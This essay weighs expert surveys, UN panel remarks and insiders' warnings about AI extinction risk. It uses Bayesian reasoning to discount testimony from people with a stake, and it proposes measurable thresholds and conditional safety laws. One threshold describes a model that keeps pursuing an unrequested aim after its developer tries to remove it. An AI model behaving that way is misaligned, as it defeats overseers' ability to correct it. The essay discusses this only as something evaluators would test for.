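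Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions assumed the "AI-doomer" perspective. If others who thought like him declined too, the results would overstate how worried the field is. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by hiding the topic in its invitations, paying people to respond and sending many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. These steps should have helped, but people could still leave after reading the questions, as Dietterich did.

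An AAAI panel surveyed 475 people and reported in March 2025 that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys predate most of the progress described in earlier sections, so researchers could have changed their minds since.

LEAP also had a wording problem. It described three scenarios for 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the fastest one a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the institute had actually asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of a world in which 90% of the panel picks "rapid", and a 70% chance of one in which 5% does. If asked for the most likely percentage, that expert would answer 5%, despite thinking rapid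 progress 30% likely. The institute corrected its wording, as readers acknowledged under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Estimates of the danger depend most on who answers. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 59 people in the field of AI safety, polled at the February summit, gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One reader of the survey remarked that people who worry about AI's present harms but do not think AGI is imminent are unlikely to attend such a summit. The survey reliably shows what people who organise their careers around this danger think of it, but it cannot show what a neutral expert would think, if there is such a person.

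Individual forecasters are also less certain than they seem when a newspaper prints only their median. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2195.

### The UN panel's caution

On 21 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's resignation, members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI spoke at an event in New York. When a reporter asked about Coxon, Joelle Barral said that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, objected that people had long treated the risk as either the end of everything or nothing at all. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, which experts still disagree about (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN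 AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*).

These remarks came from individual members and were about language more than the size of the danger. They were not a finding of the panel, though some headlines reported them as the UN rejecting the warnings. Bengio himself fears extinction. The panel had also warned earlier that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and government policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*.

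The speakers had stakes as well. Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if customers and governments stayed calm. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost nobody who knows enough to advise governments on frontier AI is free of such connections, so it makes sense to have a method for discounting testimony from people with a stake rather than ignoring it.

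Bengio's distinction is useful for reading any warning. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, applies it to Coxon's warning about the end of the decade. The claim that dangerous abilities will exist by 2030 is separate from the claims that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that everyone will die by then, and each needs its own argument. Davila Montenegro wants editors to disclose a speaker's interests, but not to treat them as proof that the speaker is insincere.

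### How much a warning should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how far to discount testimony from someone with a motive. Suppose that, before hearing any warning, we think there is a 20% chance that AI will seriously threaten human survival within ten years. Suppose also that insiders would be 90% likely to warn of the danger if it were real, and 30% likely if it were not.

Suppose the danger is real in 20 of 100 possible worlds. Insiders warn about it in 18 of those 20, and also in 24 of the 80 worlds where it isn't real. The danger is therefore real in 18 of the 42 worlds with a warning, so hearing one raises our estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 20% to 43%.

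Next, suppose that warnings are so profitable that insiders would issue one with a probability of 0.8 even if there were no danger. They then warn in 64 of the 80 safe worlds. The danger is real in 18 of the 82 worlds with a warning, or 22%, which is barely above the 20% we started with.

The likelihood ratio sums up the difference. It is the chance of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its chance if the danger is not real:

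| Who speaks | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | If it is not | Likelihood ratio | Our estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders with little to gain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Insiders who profit from warnings | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Someone who profits from calm | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 71% |

A warning from someone with a motive to warn is not evidence for or against the danger, so our estimate stays at about 20%, where it was before anyone spoke. It would fall only if insiders were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Critics who show that a company would have issued its warning even if there were no danger have removed one reason to believe in the danger, but they still have to argue against any others.

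The same rule applies to reassurance. Jensen Huang told CBS News in September that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%. He sells the chips, so he would probably say this whether or not the danger was real, and we learn little from it. We would learn more from a warning by him, as the last row of the table suggests. If insiders who profit from warnings suddenly stopped issuing them, our estimate should fall from 20% to 11%, because they would pass up the profit more often in a safe world than in a dangerous one.

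The figure of 0.8 covers every reason for a false alarm, not only profit. Someone who had spent ten years among people who fear AI might sincerely warn us even if AI were safe. Fairly strong evidence that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say therefore rules out insincerity as a source of false alarms, but they could still be sincerely mistaken.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The first row of the table is closer if it was a blunder, since he was then not trying to sell anything, and the second is closer if it was marketing. A listener who thinks the two equally likely could use 0.55 as the chance of a false alarm, which gives 29%.

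All these inputs are invented, and nobody can measure them well. But the calculation shows that the main question is how often such people would raise the alarm if nothing were wrong. It also shows why data are better than testimony. When a company with a stake lets outsiders measure its progress, as Anthropic did with METR, we can judge that progress without guessing at the company's motives.

#### Many warnings from one circle

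Warnings from colleagues aren't independent, so ten of them shouldn't make us nearly certain. If they were independent, a second warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise our estimate from 43% to 69%, and ten such warnings would raise it above 99.99%.

The calculation goes wrong because a second warning is not independent evidence if the first one caused it, or if both speakers learned the argument from the same source. Suppose that once Coxon has spoken, a colleague would back him with a probability of 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. The colleague's support then raises our estimate only from 43% to 47%. The people who warn about AI have influenced one another a good deal, so their agreement should count for less than it would if they had reached their views separately. The same applies to critics, since a good many of them rely on Vinsel's essay or on Bender's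 account of language models.

Public statements also show only the views of employees who choose to speak. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers and engineers, and each would have a 0.1% chance of resigning with a dramatic public warning even if AI were perfectly safe. The chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of danger, even if it is sincere and widely reported. The share of staff who agree with the warning would be much stronger evidence, and an outsider could measure it with an anonymous survey.

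Agreement counts for more when people base their conclusions on different evidence. If a forecaster who extrapolated from revenue agreed with a mathematician who had studied the new proofs, that would be more convincing than agreement between two forecasters who both relied on Anthropic's data.

### Observations that would settle it

Testimony matters less once there is something to measure. The thresholds in this table are partly arbitrary, but people on both sides could agree to them, or to better ones, before the results come in:

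| Observation | Threshold | Date | View it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI invents training methods it has not seen | It matches the full gain of the human method, for three methods published after its training | End of 2027 | Superintelligence is near. Less than half the gain would favour those who think AI lacks judgement |
| AI speeds up coding inside AI companies | Tenfold, in randomised trials | End of 2027 | The AI Futures Project's. Less than threefold would count against it |
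| AI progress accelerates | Outside evaluators find two companies improving models at four times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | End of 2027 | Self-improvement is compounding. Twice the rate or less would suggest that research is getting harder about as fast as AI gets better at it |
| AI completes real requests from companies' own staff | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | End of 2028 | Superintelligence is near. Less than one hour would favour the sceptics |
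| Progress stalls despite more computing power | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 5 points in a year when the largest training run at least triples in size | Any year up to 2028 | LeCun's and Marcus's, that current methods lack something essential |
| Productivity rises across the economy | American output per hour grows by more than 4% a year for three years | End of 2030 | AI is transforming the economy quickly. Less than 2.5% would favour Narayanan and Kapoor |
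| Models keep unwanted aims | Evaluators find a model in ordinary use pursuing the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks, after its developer tried to remove it | End of 2028 | Superintelligence would be dangerous |

Some of the numbers come from published forecasts. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply that coding will be about 10 times faster by the end of 2027. The forecasters say the best models have been gaining about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, so a gain of less than 5 in a year would break the trend. A year with little new computing power would not count, since nobody claims that progress will continue without it.

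The test on real requests starts from roughly 12 minutes, the figure Naam's comparison implies for OpenAI's staff in September 2026. Reaching eight hours would take a little over five doublings, which would put it in mid-2028 if the figure doubled every four months and in late 2029 if it doubled every seven. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours on METR's own benchmark in 2028, and its experts expected this in 2030. AI may already have passed that mark on the benchmark's tidy tasks, but requests from staff are a harder and more useful test.

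The most informative test is probably whether a model can invent training methods. Epoch AI tested this with only one method, and the better model achieved 15% of the human gain. Using three methods would guard against one lucky result, and using recent ones would keep the model from reproducing an answer from its training data.

Productivity is the least informative indicator of superintelligence because it lags behind what AI can do. US output per hour grew by about 3% a year in its best recent decade, which began in the mid-1990s, so 4% would be extraordinary. A superforecaster interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compared AI to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve and discharges more slowly into the economy, as one city after another changes its rules.

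Many results will fall between the thresholds. If coding speeds up fivefold by the end of 2027, for instance, both sides can say they were roughly right, and both should become less confident. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that even at the end of 2026, it would probably be hard to be sure whether AI would take off in 2027.

### Acting before the answer is in

Most of these dates fall after September 2027, by which time Amodei thinks a swarm of AI agents might do enormous damage. Governments and companies will therefore have to decide, without the results, whether to act or wait.

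The case for precaution depends on how much people could lose. Suppose a set of safety rules would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but delay advanced AI by a year, and a million people would die because new medicines arrived a year later. With 8 billion people alive, the rules would prevent more deaths than they caused, on average, if the risk of extinction was above 0.125%. They would prevent an average of 80 million deaths from extinction if the risk was Hubinger's 10%, and 80 deaths if it was the one in 10 million that Andrew Ng suggested in 2023.

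The decision in this example would be the same whether the risk is 5% or 20%, but it depends heavily on whether the risk is 1% or one in 10 million. People mainly disagree about that larger gap. Davila Montenegro argues that a credible mechanism for severe harm can justify precaution before anyone has a precise probability. That seems right for measures that impose little burden, such as independent evaluation or limits on what an AI system can do without a person's approval, but more burdensome ones need at least a rough estimate of the probability.

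Critics can also dispute the other inputs. Nobody knows that a given rule would cut the risk by a tenth, and it might increase the risk, for instance by holding back careful companies while careless ones carry on. A year's delay could also mean many more than a million deaths that AI would have prevented, if it turns out to be as good at medicine as Amodei hopes. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them would affect everyone. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, which means strengthening defences against many kinds of attack or accident, whatever their cause.

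Philosophers raise a more general objection called "Pascal's mugging". If a tiny chance of an enormous loss justifies a sacrifice, anyone can demand a sacrifice by describing a large enough loss. This is a fair reason to ignore a one-in-a-billion scenario with no mechanism behind it. The objection is weaker against a risk that many specialists put at several per cent, even if we discount their estimates heavily because of where they work and whom they know.

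Other critics would wait because they expect AI to pass through several stages before it could threaten everyone, with a clear chance for people to stop it at each one. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Waiting does have an advantage, since rules written in 2028 would draw on better evidence than rules written now. But a checkpoint is useful only if people notice it and have the means to act. If a law takes two years to pass and an AI ability doubles every four months, that ability will have grown 64-fold by the time the law passes.

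Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by passing conditional rules now. A law might require companies to meet stricter safety standards before training a larger model if outside evaluators find that AI is progressing at four times its earlier rate. If LeCun and Marcus are right, the law will cost little beyond the evaluators' salaries, because the condition will never be met. The standards will already be in place when they are needed if Amodei is right.

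Companies have a poor record of keeping conditional promises they make to themselves, as the history of Anthropic's safety policy shows. A company near the threshold would also have an incentive to dispute the measurement. A law of this kind would therefore have to give evaluators the right to see a company's internal data and publish their conclusions. METR currently needs Anthropic's permission to do either.
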